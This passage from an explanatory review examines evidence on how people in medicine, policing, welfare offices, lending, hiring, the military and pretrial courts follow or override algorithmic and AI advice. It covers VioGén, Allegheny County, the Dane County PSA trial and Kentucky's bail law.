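Most of these experiments found that more experienced doctors resist wrong advice better. In Pesapane's study, the least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the altered suggestions they saw first, and the most experienced followed 30.0%. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, as did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates. Pathologists who were more confident while using the AI tended to rely on it more, so a doctor's confidence in a joint decision doesn't reliably show that they have checked it.

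Even a few years of training may affect how doctors respond to wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology residents on cases with right or deliberately wrong estimates of cancer risk. The residents chose the correct next step in 84.0% of cases when the estimate was right and 67.3% when it was wrong. Diagnostic accuracy fell among residents early in their training but stayed stable among advanced ones.

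Doctors can make mistakes by rejecting correct advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied the diagnosis of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, examiners disregarded correct AI advice and made a wrong diagnosis. Non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a mistake after receiving correct advice. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*, junior radiologists also changed their diagnoses more often than senior ones (30.0% vs 21.2%), and most of the changes in both groups were improvements. Junior doctors may therefore be sensible to follow advice more often, since they know less.

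Doctors do not seem to defer to machines more than to colleagues. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. In breast screening, where two people normally read each mammogram, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion if it came from an AI than if it came from a human. Their odds of reaching the right final decision were about twice as high.

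### Evidence from routine care

Hospital records show what doctors do with real patients, but they rarely show which advice was wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, read by 389 radiologists as an American hospital system introduced AI software. The software moved scans it judged suspicious to the top of the queue and marked them with an orange alert. It left other scans in place and marked them with a grey indicator.

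Radiologists rejected 30% of the software's alerts in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. They agreed with the software in 97% of the cases where it found no clot. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the fall in rejections could reflect learning or growing automation bias. If 12% of alerts were false, the radiologists may have rejected exactly the false ones. If 30% were false, they were accepting at least 18 of every 30 false alarms by the second year.

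Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the software's alerts while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients differed greatly, some of these radiologists must have been relying on the software too much or too little. Unlike in most of the experiments, experience was not clearly related to how often they agreed with the software. Patients' death rates stayed about the same after the software was introduced, which is evidence against a large increase in fatal mistakes but doesn't rule out a small one.

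Breast screening provides stronger evidence because a Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. If radiologists had often missed cancers because the AI did not flag them, more cancers should have been diagnosed between screenings in the AI group. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result rules out a large increase. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

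This result is compatible with the sharp drop in detection that Taib and colleagues found. Suppose software misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and its failure to flag them lowers readers' chance of finding each one from 71% to 39%. Readers then find about three fewer of those 10, but they still find more cancers overall if the software helps them find four more of the other 90.

Long-term use might also weaken the skills that doctors need to catch errors. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who examine the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. They found such growths in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The researchers did not assign the AI at random, so a change in the patients could explain some of the decline. Nobody yet knows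 whether the decline lasts.

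## What happens in offices, policing and the military?

Public offices can rarely find out whether staff should have followed the software's advice, whereas a biopsy can eventually show this for a radiologist. If police protect a woman and her husband never attacks her again, nobody knows whether the protection stopped him or he would not have attacked her anyway. The evidence therefore comes mainly from records of how often staff depart from advice, occasional malfunctions that reveal which advice was wrong, and experiments with invented cases.

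### Spain's VioGén

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, the software estimates the risk that he will attack her again. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) describes the procedure, which has five main steps:

1. An officer goes through an online form with the woman and marks each risk factor as present or absent. The form had 39 items in one version, covering such things as weapons, jealousy, drug use, pregnancy and economic dependence. The officer can also consult police databases and witnesses.
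2. A formula gives some answers more weight than others and assigns the case a risk level: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme.
3. The officer can raise the level by hand if the danger seems greater.
4. The officer chooses from the protection measures for that level. For the lowest levels, police mainly make follow-up calls or discreet checks. For the highest, they may track the man's movements or guard the woman's home.
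5. The officer sends the form and the score to the prosecutors and judges in the case. Police later repeat the assessment with a second form, more often if the risk is high.

A 2014 study found that officers kept the software's level in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch. Spanish officials gave the New York Times a similar figure for a 2024 investigation, which The Star republished. It is unclear whether anyone had measured the rate again since the 2014 study.

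The investigation also examined judicial reports on 98 women whose current or former partners had killed them after a VioGén assessment. The software had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. Spain's Interior Ministry objected that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was not the partner the police had assessed.

These figures do not prove automation bias. In 2024, VioGén rated about 83% of active cases as low or negligible risk. If its ratings were unrelated to the real danger, we would expect about 81 of the 98 women to have had such a rating. Only 55 did, so women at the higher levels seem to have been almost four times as likely to be killed, even though they received more protection. This is a rough estimate, because the 83% describes a single moment and the killings took place over many years.

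A low rating followed by an attack is also not necessarily a mistake, because low risk does not mean no risk. The ministry says that 14% of women at low risk and 8% of those at negligible risk have reported further harm. According to AlgorithmWatch, VioGén's developers measured its accuracy by the area under the curve, which ranged from 0.658 to 0.8. This means that if we pick at random one woman who is attacked again and one who is not, the software gives the first woman the higher score 66% to 80% of the time. It gets many cases wrong, but an officer can correct them only with information that the software lacks or misuses.

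The 95% figure doesn't show how often officers had such information, so they may have raised exactly the levels that needed raising or ignored clear warnings. If they can only raise a level, as AlgorithmWatch's description suggests, any level that is too high will count as accepted. Resources matter too. A police commander in Seville told the New York Times that his teams receive about 20 new cases a day and could not possibly protect every victim.

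Some of the advice was bad because it was based on bad information. One woman, Luz, said she was repeatedly labelled low risk because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything, and her level rose to extreme only after a specialist lawyer helped her. An officer who accepts a low score in such a case may have no evidence that contradicts it. Accepting the score is then not automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues define it, although confidence in the software might explain why the officer asked no further questions.

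The case of Stefany González Escarraman comes closer. In 2016 she told police near Seville that her husband had punched and choked her, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day she went to court with a swollen black eye to ask for a restraining order. The judge refused, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record, and about a month later he killed her. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk properly. The judge had strong evidence of danger, but we can't know whether the judge would have decided differently without the score.

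A score can also influence people who have never used the software. VioGén rated Lobna Hemid's case as low risk, and her husband then largely ignored a restraining order. When her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help, the lawyer told him that the police would do nothing because of the score. Her husband killed her in 2022, seven weeks after the assessment.

In January 2025 the government announced a new version, VioGén 2. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the software can no longer label a woman as facing no risk, that police must enter more information, and that some women will get personalised protection plans. These changes may improve the advice, but they do not directly address how officers respond when it is wrong.

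### How much work does it take to disagree?

Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The Berlin research institute HIIG reports that the profiling form offered fixed answers, with 22 to choose from for the question about a person's main obstacle to returning to work. The software put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

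The labour ministry intended the profile as advice, which clerks could refuse. Early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* indicate that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most clerks lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if a decision turned out badly. The EDPS found that some local managers discouraged or even forbade overrides. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, argues that researchers have concentrated too much on the limits of human thinking and too little on such working conditions. The government eventually decided to scrap the system.

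Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, disagreed with their software much more often. They decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses government records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool predicts a high enough risk that a child will end up in care, it labels the case a "mandatory" investigation. Staff can then decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

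The county later found that a fault had made the tool show some wrong scores, often because it had read information in the records as zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the staff had done.

Staff investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake, overriding the label in the rest. They also noticed when scores were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases.

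The staff took some account of the tool. Before its introduction, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. A "wrong" score here means one that differed from the tool's intended calculation. Even a correctly calculated score was only a forecast, and many of the wrong scores were off by very little. Some of the children with mistaken labels may well have needed an investigation.

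| System | What disagreeing involved | Advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| VioGén, all assessments | Raising the risk level by hand | About 5% |
| Polish job centres, all profiles | Refusing the profile, with little time and some fear of supervisors | Just under 1% |
| Allegheny County, mandatory labels only | Getting a supervisor's approval | 34% |

Allegheny County had the most formal obstacle to disagreement and by far the most overrides. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff overrode the tool because they could still see the original records and hear what the caller said, and because they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. People hired later might not have the same skill. The researchers could not test either explanation, because the fault was an accident and they could not vary the working conditions.

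The three rates are also not fully comparable. The Allegheny figure covers only the cases with the strongest advice. The tool there predicted one kind of risk, but staff also had to consider recent investigations, available resources and the allegation itself. A worker could therefore trust the score completely and still decide against an investigation. In Poland, by contrast, a clerk who refused a profile was rejecting the software's answer to the same question the clerk had to decide.

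### Special cases in credit lending

Banks lose business when they refuse a good customer and lose money when they lend to a bad one, so they have reason to want staff who can depart from a system's advice. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied how German lenders decide on consumer loans of up to about a million euros. They held a discussion with 13 experts and then interviewed 19, ten of whom worked for lenders.

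The lenders' software rates each loan application green, yellow or red. Green means the adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the software could not reach a clear result, so the adviser passes the case to a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently. Staff therefore spend most of their effort on cases that the software marks as uncertain.

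This arrangement doesn't catch cases where the software gives a wrong result with high confidence. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension was due to start. The payment easily covered the gap, but the software would register only that he had no income and always reject him. The adviser said staff can overrule such a result. Another bank employee recalled processing a home loan by hand for parents on parental leave, because the standard procedure didn't cover their circumstances.

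Human judgement could also work against customers. One adviser complained that colleagues in the credit department sometimes refused a sound business because the bank had once lost money on another firm in the same sector.

Züger and colleagues found that staff may be less willing to depart from the advice if they fear serious consequences for a wrong decision. Some staff also overestimated the software, calling it "AI" when, according to managers, it followed fairly simple rules written by the bank. Someone who thinks the software has learned from thousands of similar customers has more reason to defer to it than someone who knows it is applying a fixed rule about income.

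The interviewees insisted that people, not the software, made the decisions. But the study gives no override rates, so we can't check this claim against what they did. People more easily remember an unusual case they rescued than the hundreds of green and red lights they followed.

### Biased recommendations in hiring

An adviser who speaks to the man with the severance payment can see why the software is wrong, but discrimination is harder to spot because each decision may look reasonable on its own. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would correct racially biased hiring recommendations. Their results matter to many applicants because, in a 2024 survey they cite, only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

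The 528 participants, recruited online in the United States, chose candidates for 16 jobs, ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round they had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all equally well qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable. Anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate therefore had to pick two people from one group and one from the other.

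Participants did the first round without advice. In the other three rounds they saw neutral, moderately biased or completely biased recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers based the moderate bias on how real language models had ranked résumés, and also tested the same bias in reverse.

| Recommendations | Chose more white candidates, high-paid jobs | Chose more white candidates, low-paid jobs |
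|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Usually favoured white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Always favoured white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Usually favoured non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Always favoured non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

With moderately biased advice, participants' choices matched the AI's almost exactly. For high-paid jobs, for example, the AI favoured white candidates about 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time. Participants resisted slightly when the advice was completely biased. Even those who thought the recommendations were poor often moved towards the candidates the AI favoured.

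Following the advice may have been reasonable in any single round, because the candidates were equally good and nothing in their résumés showed that the AI's choice was wrong. The bias was visible only as a pattern over many decisions, and each participant saw just one round of moderately biased advice and one of completely biased advice. A recruiter who carefully checks each recommendation could miss the same pattern for months. An employer would be more likely to find it by comparing the software's recommendations across hundreds of applicants.

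Real candidates are seldom so evenly matched, and a recruiter who sees a clear difference in quality might resist the AI's advice more. Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing. Taking the test first seemed to shift choices by about 13% towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

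### Selective adherence

The participants in the hiring experiment followed biased advice in either direction. People may instead follow advice more readily when it matches their prior beliefs or stereotypes, which is called selective adherence. A human reviewer might then correct the software's mistakes about one group but not its mistakes about another. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for this in three experiments in the Netherlands. They also tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert.

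Participants acted as members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written assessment by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Half were told that the scores came from an algorithm, and half that they came from human consultants. The instructions described the scores as 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score was never the one with the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide which source to believe.

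| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, first two experiments (1,509) | 11.1% | 10.5% |
| Civil servants, third experiment (1,345) | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The citizens showed no special deference to the algorithm. Almost nine in ten rejected the teacher score, whoever had produced it. The experiments are weaker evidence on whether people rely on algorithms too much, since nobody knows which teacher would have performed worst. If the score really was 95% accurate, many of the citizens were wrong to reject it.

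In the second experiment, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname for half of the participants and a Dutch one for the rest. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% let her go if she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% if she had the Dutch name. This is weak evidence of selective adherence, because the difference was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in the predicted direction alone. Most of the difference also came from participants who thought that consultants had produced the scores (12.9% and 6.2%). With the algorithm's scores, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%, but the experiment was too small to show that the two kinds of advice differed in this respect.

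The third experiment, with civil servants, took place in February 2021, just after a scandal had brought down the Dutch government. The tax authority had selected childcare benefit claims for closer checks with an algorithm that used nationality as one of its criteria. Officials checked the selected claims by hand, but the Dutch data protection authority found that their investigations were also discriminatory. Officials wrongly accused many families of fraud, and some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

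The civil servants showed the opposite pattern from the citizens. They let the teacher with the lowest score go in 5.0% of cases if she had the Moroccan name and in 8.3% if she had the Dutch name. They were also less willing to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants alert to discrimination and suspicious of algorithms. A third of the civil servants mentioned it when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference between the algorithm and the consultants was small and could have been due to chance.

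Civil servants might also have hidden their prejudices, especially since a government-owned organisation ran the survey. Without a survey of civil servants from before the scandal, we can't tell how much the scandal changed their answers, or whether any change lasted.

Some evidence from real decisions comes from Allegheny County, where staff investigated slightly fewer cases involving Black children and slightly more involving white children after the county introduced its tool. Among cases that qualified for the mandatory label, investigations rose for both groups. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore found no sign that staff followed the tool in a way that increased racial disparities. The same question arises when judges depart from risk scores.

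### Identifying military targets

Armed forces use advisory systems to find targets faster. Kahn and colleagues report that the American Maven Smart System helped a team of twenty perform about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. The United States reportedly used the same system extensively in its 2026 war against Iran. Little public evidence exists on how often users of such systems reject bad advice.

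Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by comparing the shape of its wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at the aircraft in each. They gave a first answer, usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

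They compared the cadets with members of the public who had done the same task in 2022, as part of a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. To make the groups more alike, they used only the 702 respondents who had attended university and were no older than 25. The main analysis covers the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
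|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed answer to match wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated rate of following wrong advice, among rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and got AI advice in about four out of nine, which makes about 524 rounds, close to the 516 in the table. In roughly half of these, the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. The last row leaves those rounds out, which doubles the rates. The rates would probably be higher still among people whose first answer was right, since people who had already made the same mistake as the AI could not switch to it.

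Kahn and colleagues conclude that people rejected right advice much more often than they adopted wrong advice, but their count of rejections appears to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, 229 rejections would mean the cadets rejected right advice almost 90% of the time. Yet the cadets had answered 77% of the practice rounds correctly, so many of them probably agreed with the AI from the start. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

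The cadets did resist wrong advice better than the public, but the reason is less clear. They knew more about AI and were better at the task. The public got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. However, the cadets still resisted wrong advice better after the researchers adjusted for AI knowledge, practice scores, age and sex, and none of these factors predicted who would follow it. Military training may explain the difference, or the 236 cadets who volunteered, out of 529 invited, may have been unusually careful.

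Cadets changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when told it was still in testing (4.6%). The public made almost no distinction (11.7% and 11.4%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group, which was also true of the Dutch citizens but not of the Dutch civil servants. The cadets' caution about advisers still in testing made sense given what they had been told, but it could not help them in this experiment because those advisers were wrong as often as the ones described as extensively tested.

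An officer's good judgement may not help if the rules require officers to trust the system. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that searches for suspected combatants, said its operators had only seconds to review each target. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that what mattered was the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If commanders approve strikes based on uncertain identifications, an operator who follows the rules and checks every recommendation against them can still approve many wrong targets.

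## Do judges follow risk scores?

American judges depart from risk scores far more often than Spanish police officers depart from VioGén's ratings. In a Wisconsin trial, the judge went against the recommendation in about 30% of cases, while the Spanish police did so in about 5%. But a high override rate does not rule out automation bias, because a judge can reject good advice in some cases and still accept bad advice in others.

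### How a score reaches the judge

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant must stay in jail until trial. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, set conditions such as bail money or a curfew, or refuse release. The legal aim is to use the mildest conditions that will bring the defendant back to court and protect the public.

According to Albright, more than 40 counties use a risk assessment instrument called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It works as follows:

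1. Court staff enter nine facts, mostly about the defendant's criminal history. Age is the only demographic fact, and the formula uses neither race nor gender.
2. The formula adds up whole-number points for these facts. Its designers derived the points from a statistical analysis of 750,000 cases and rounded them. A fact that multiplied the odds of misconduct by 2.2, for example, would be worth two points.
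3. The points produce one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime.
4. A second formula combines the scores with other information, such as the county's resources, and recommends how to treat the defendant.

The last step, turning a score into a recommendation, is a policy choice, because a score cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. Kentucky used its own checklist, which gave defendants up to 24 points and rated totals of 0 to 5 as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. In June 2011, a new law recommended leniency, meaning release without money bail, for everyone at low or moderate risk. About 90% of cases scored below 14 points, although judges had previously been lenient in only 32%. Albright calculates that a cutoff at 4 points would have matched what judges were already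 doing.

*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) describes hearings in four large urban courts. A court officer presents the score, the prosecutor and the public defender each summarise the case and recommend an outcome, and the judge rules. Court staff most often estimated that a hearing lasts five minutes. In Kentucky, an officer gave the judge the information by telephone, including the risk level but not the number of points. To override the recommendation, the judge only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

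Most of these tools are simple statistical formulas, though people often call them AI. In their review *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found only one working system that used more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Albright describes COMPAS, the commercial tool at issue in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*, as a black-box machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, however, cite attempts to reconstruct it that suggest a formula close to simple addition.

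The tools are moderately accurate. Six pretrial instruments scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on area under the curve, the measure VioGén's developers used. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A judge who always follows such a tool will make many mistakes, but ignoring it may also lead to many.

### The Wisconsin trial

The first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a defendant's first hearing, the judge chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. According to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025), a single judge made all the decisions and saw the risk score, called the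 PSA, only in even-numbered cases.

The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation about 70% of the time, but the judge usually made the same choice without seeing it. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 2 to 10 points. So in every 100 cases, the judge would have disagreed with the PSA in roughly 30, and seeing its recommendation changed about six of those decisions. When the two still disagreed, the PSA was usually harsher.

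Ben-Michael and colleagues then tested whether the PSA improved the judge's decisions. They counted two kinds of error: a signature bond for someone who was then arrested for a new crime, and cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested for a new crime if given a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, because it depends on what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Random assignment provides a way around this, as an example with invented numbers shows.

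| Per 100 defendants | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay out of trouble on a signature bond | 75 | 75 |
| Of these, received a signature bond (visible) | 60 | 62 |
| Of these, received cash bail (invisible) | 15 | 13 |

Cases were randomly chosen to come with a PSA, so the top row should be about the same in both columns. Whatever that number is, two more correct signature bonds mean two fewer unnecessary demands for cash. The researchers can therefore measure the change in these errors even though they don't know that the number is 75 and can't see which demands were unnecessary.

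The PSA made no statistically significant difference to either kind of error or to the total, and the same was true for men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants separately. Ben-Michael and colleagues call their estimates relatively precise, but a rough calculation from the number of cases gives a margin of error of six or seven percentage points for the total error rate, before any statistical adjustment. The PSA changed only about 6% of decisions, so the trial could easily have missed the effect even if every change had been a mistake, or every change an improvement. The complete trial, with about two and a half times as many cases, should be able to detect an effect of that size.

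The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the county had always followed the PSA. Nobody did this in the trial, so they could calculate only a range of possible results. Following the PSA would have led to unnecessary demands for cash more often than the judge's decisions did, but it is unclear whether it would have led to more or fewer mistaken signature bonds. The judge's decisions were better if one unnecessary demand for cash is at least 1.78 times as bad as one mistaken signature bond. Below that ratio, the data do not show which was better. Llama 3, an older language model given the same facts as the PSA, was also harsher than the judge.

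Some of the PSA's harshness may come from the second formula, which sets the threshold for cash bail. The county could raise that threshold without changing the scores. The comparison is therefore a fair test of the recommendations, but it does not show that the judge was better than the PSA at ranking defendants by risk.

### Can the design of a trial change the judge?

Raji and Liu argue that a trial like this one can influence how closely a judge follows a score. A judge who sees the PSA in only half of the cases may want to treat all defendants alike, and the easiest way to do that is to ignore the PSA altogether. The trial would then underestimate the effect of a score that the judge saw in every case.

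Suppose that following every recommendation would raise the use of cash bail by 20 percentage points. Suppose also that a judge who disagrees with a recommendation follows it anyway 40% of the time if they see the PSA in half of their cases, and 60% of the time if they see it in all of them. The trial would measure an increase of 8 points (40% of 20), but using the PSA in every case would cause an increase of 12 points (60% of 20).

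A trial that showed judges only half the warnings could also overestimate the effect. Judges may be able to handle only so many high-risk warnings and start to disregard them as they become more frequent. They may also lose trust as they see the tool make mistakes, in which case the result depends on the accuracy of the tool the researchers chose to test.

Raji and Liu simulated these possibilities with the Dane County data. Changing how the cases with a PSA were divided among imaginary judges changed the estimated effect by a factor of up to ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. These results follow from the behaviour they assumed, so they do not show that the real judge behaved this way. The original researchers had found no significant sign that a PSA in one case affected the judge's next decisions. Raji and Liu reply that this test shuffled the order of the cases but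 kept the share with a PSA at one half, so it could not detect behaviour that depended on that share.

An experiment could avoid the problem by giving some judges the score in every case and others in none. It would need many judges, because judges decide differently even without a score.

### Influence that fades

Several American courts introduced risk scores for everyone at once, so researchers can compare decisions before and after. These studies cover far more judges than the Wisconsin trial, but other changes that happened at the same time can distort their results.

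At first glance, Kentucky's 2011 law seems to have achieved little. Megan Stevenson found, in a study summarised in *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), that the risk assessment tool recommended immediate release without money bail for 90% of defendants, but the share actually released this way rose only to 35% and then fell back towards its original level.

Albright studied about 131,000 initial bail decisions made in Kentucky between March 2011 and June 2013, before and after a law introduced a recommendation of lenient bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Officers could already tell judges the risk level before the law, so the main change was the recommendation. Judges had given lenient bail to about 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, and the law raised this by about 15 percentage points. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation.

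Some of the increase might have come from judges who had not previously asked for the risk level. Albright estimates that judges were already using it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other cases, she estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people facing minor charges who had no risk factors, even though judges could learn almost nothing new about them from the risk level.

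Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the state recommended release. This fits McLaughlin and Spiess's model of blame, but some judges may instead have followed the recommendation out of respect for the law, since it came from the legislature.

The large effect Albright found is compatible with widespread disregard for the advice. The law raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail by half, from 31% to about 46%, but more than half still faced it against the recommendation. The law changed the outcome for about 15 of every 69 defendants who would otherwise have faced money bail, or roughly one in five. The proportion was much the same in Wisconsin, where the PSA changed about six of every 30 decisions that would have gone against it.

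The court in Travis County, Texas, adopted risk scores overnight. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) compare people booked into jail just before and just after the change. Release without money bail rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted beyond two months. Violent crime by people awaiting trial did not increase, though non-violent crime may have. An earlier version of the study found that poor defendants accounted for most of the changes, which makes sense because they cannot pay bail.

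Virginia uses a risk score after conviction to identify low-risk offenders who could receive an alternative to prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the final version of the study found that the scores' influence decreased over time.

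| Place | Decision | Effect of the tool | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Bail | Lenient bail up 15 points at low or moderate risk | Overall release rate fell back |
| Travis County, Texas | Bail | Release without money up 6.5%, detention down 8.5% | Two months at most |
| Virginia | Sentencing | Higher scores lengthened sentences, lower scores shortened them | Weakened over time |
| Dane County, Wisconsin | Bail | Agreement with the PSA up 5.6 points | No evidence on change over time |

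The decline in Kentucky is the opposite of what happened in the American hospital system where radiologists rejected fewer of the software's alerts in its second year. Esthappan links the decline to waning support from the court administration. A judge who receives a memo and some training may try the score for a while and then return to old habits. Judges also get little feedback that could build trust in the score, since a defendant who returns to court without incident gives them no reason to think about it.

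Another study of Virginia suggests that risk scores have more influence. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes research by Yi-Jen Ho on over 50,000 convictions for drug offences, fraud and larceny. Recommending an alternative punishment made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug offences, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny.

Ho also found that about 14% of offenders reoffended when the judge accepted the recommendation, and about 26% when the judge jailed them instead. He concludes that following the recommendations reduces crime. But the judges may have jailed the people who seemed most likely to reoffend, using details the tool did not have. If so, their good judgement would explain part of the difference.

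### Which judges improve on the score?

A judge who releases more people than the tool recommends will usually see more misconduct, but this may reflect leniency rather than poor predictions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 70% of defendants, they ask how many would have missed court or committed a crime if the judge had instead released the 70% with the lowest risk scores.

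The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed, so the researchers have to estimate how many of them would have committed misconduct. They use the fact that the court they studied, in a large mid-Atlantic city, assigned judges to cases roughly at random. Suppose that among defendants with low scores, a judge who releases 60% sees misconduct by 10% of those released, and a judge who releases 80% sees misconduct by 12%. If the trend continues, a judge who released all of them would see misconduct by about 14%. This estimate depends on extending the trend correctly, but the researchers got similar results with several methods.

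On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. About 10% did better than the algorithm, or about six of the 62 judges reported by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

The best judges overrode about as often as the others, so override rates alone could not have identified them. As far as the recorded facts show, they also overrode in similar cases. They resembled the other judges in age, politics and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

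The difference between the stronger and weaker judges seems to lie in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which does little to predict misconduct, and too little to aggravating circumstances, which predict it better. They also overreacted to shocking events, becoming much more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. In a survey, the weaker judges put more importance on demographic factors such as race, and the stronger ones on mental health, drug problems and financial resources.

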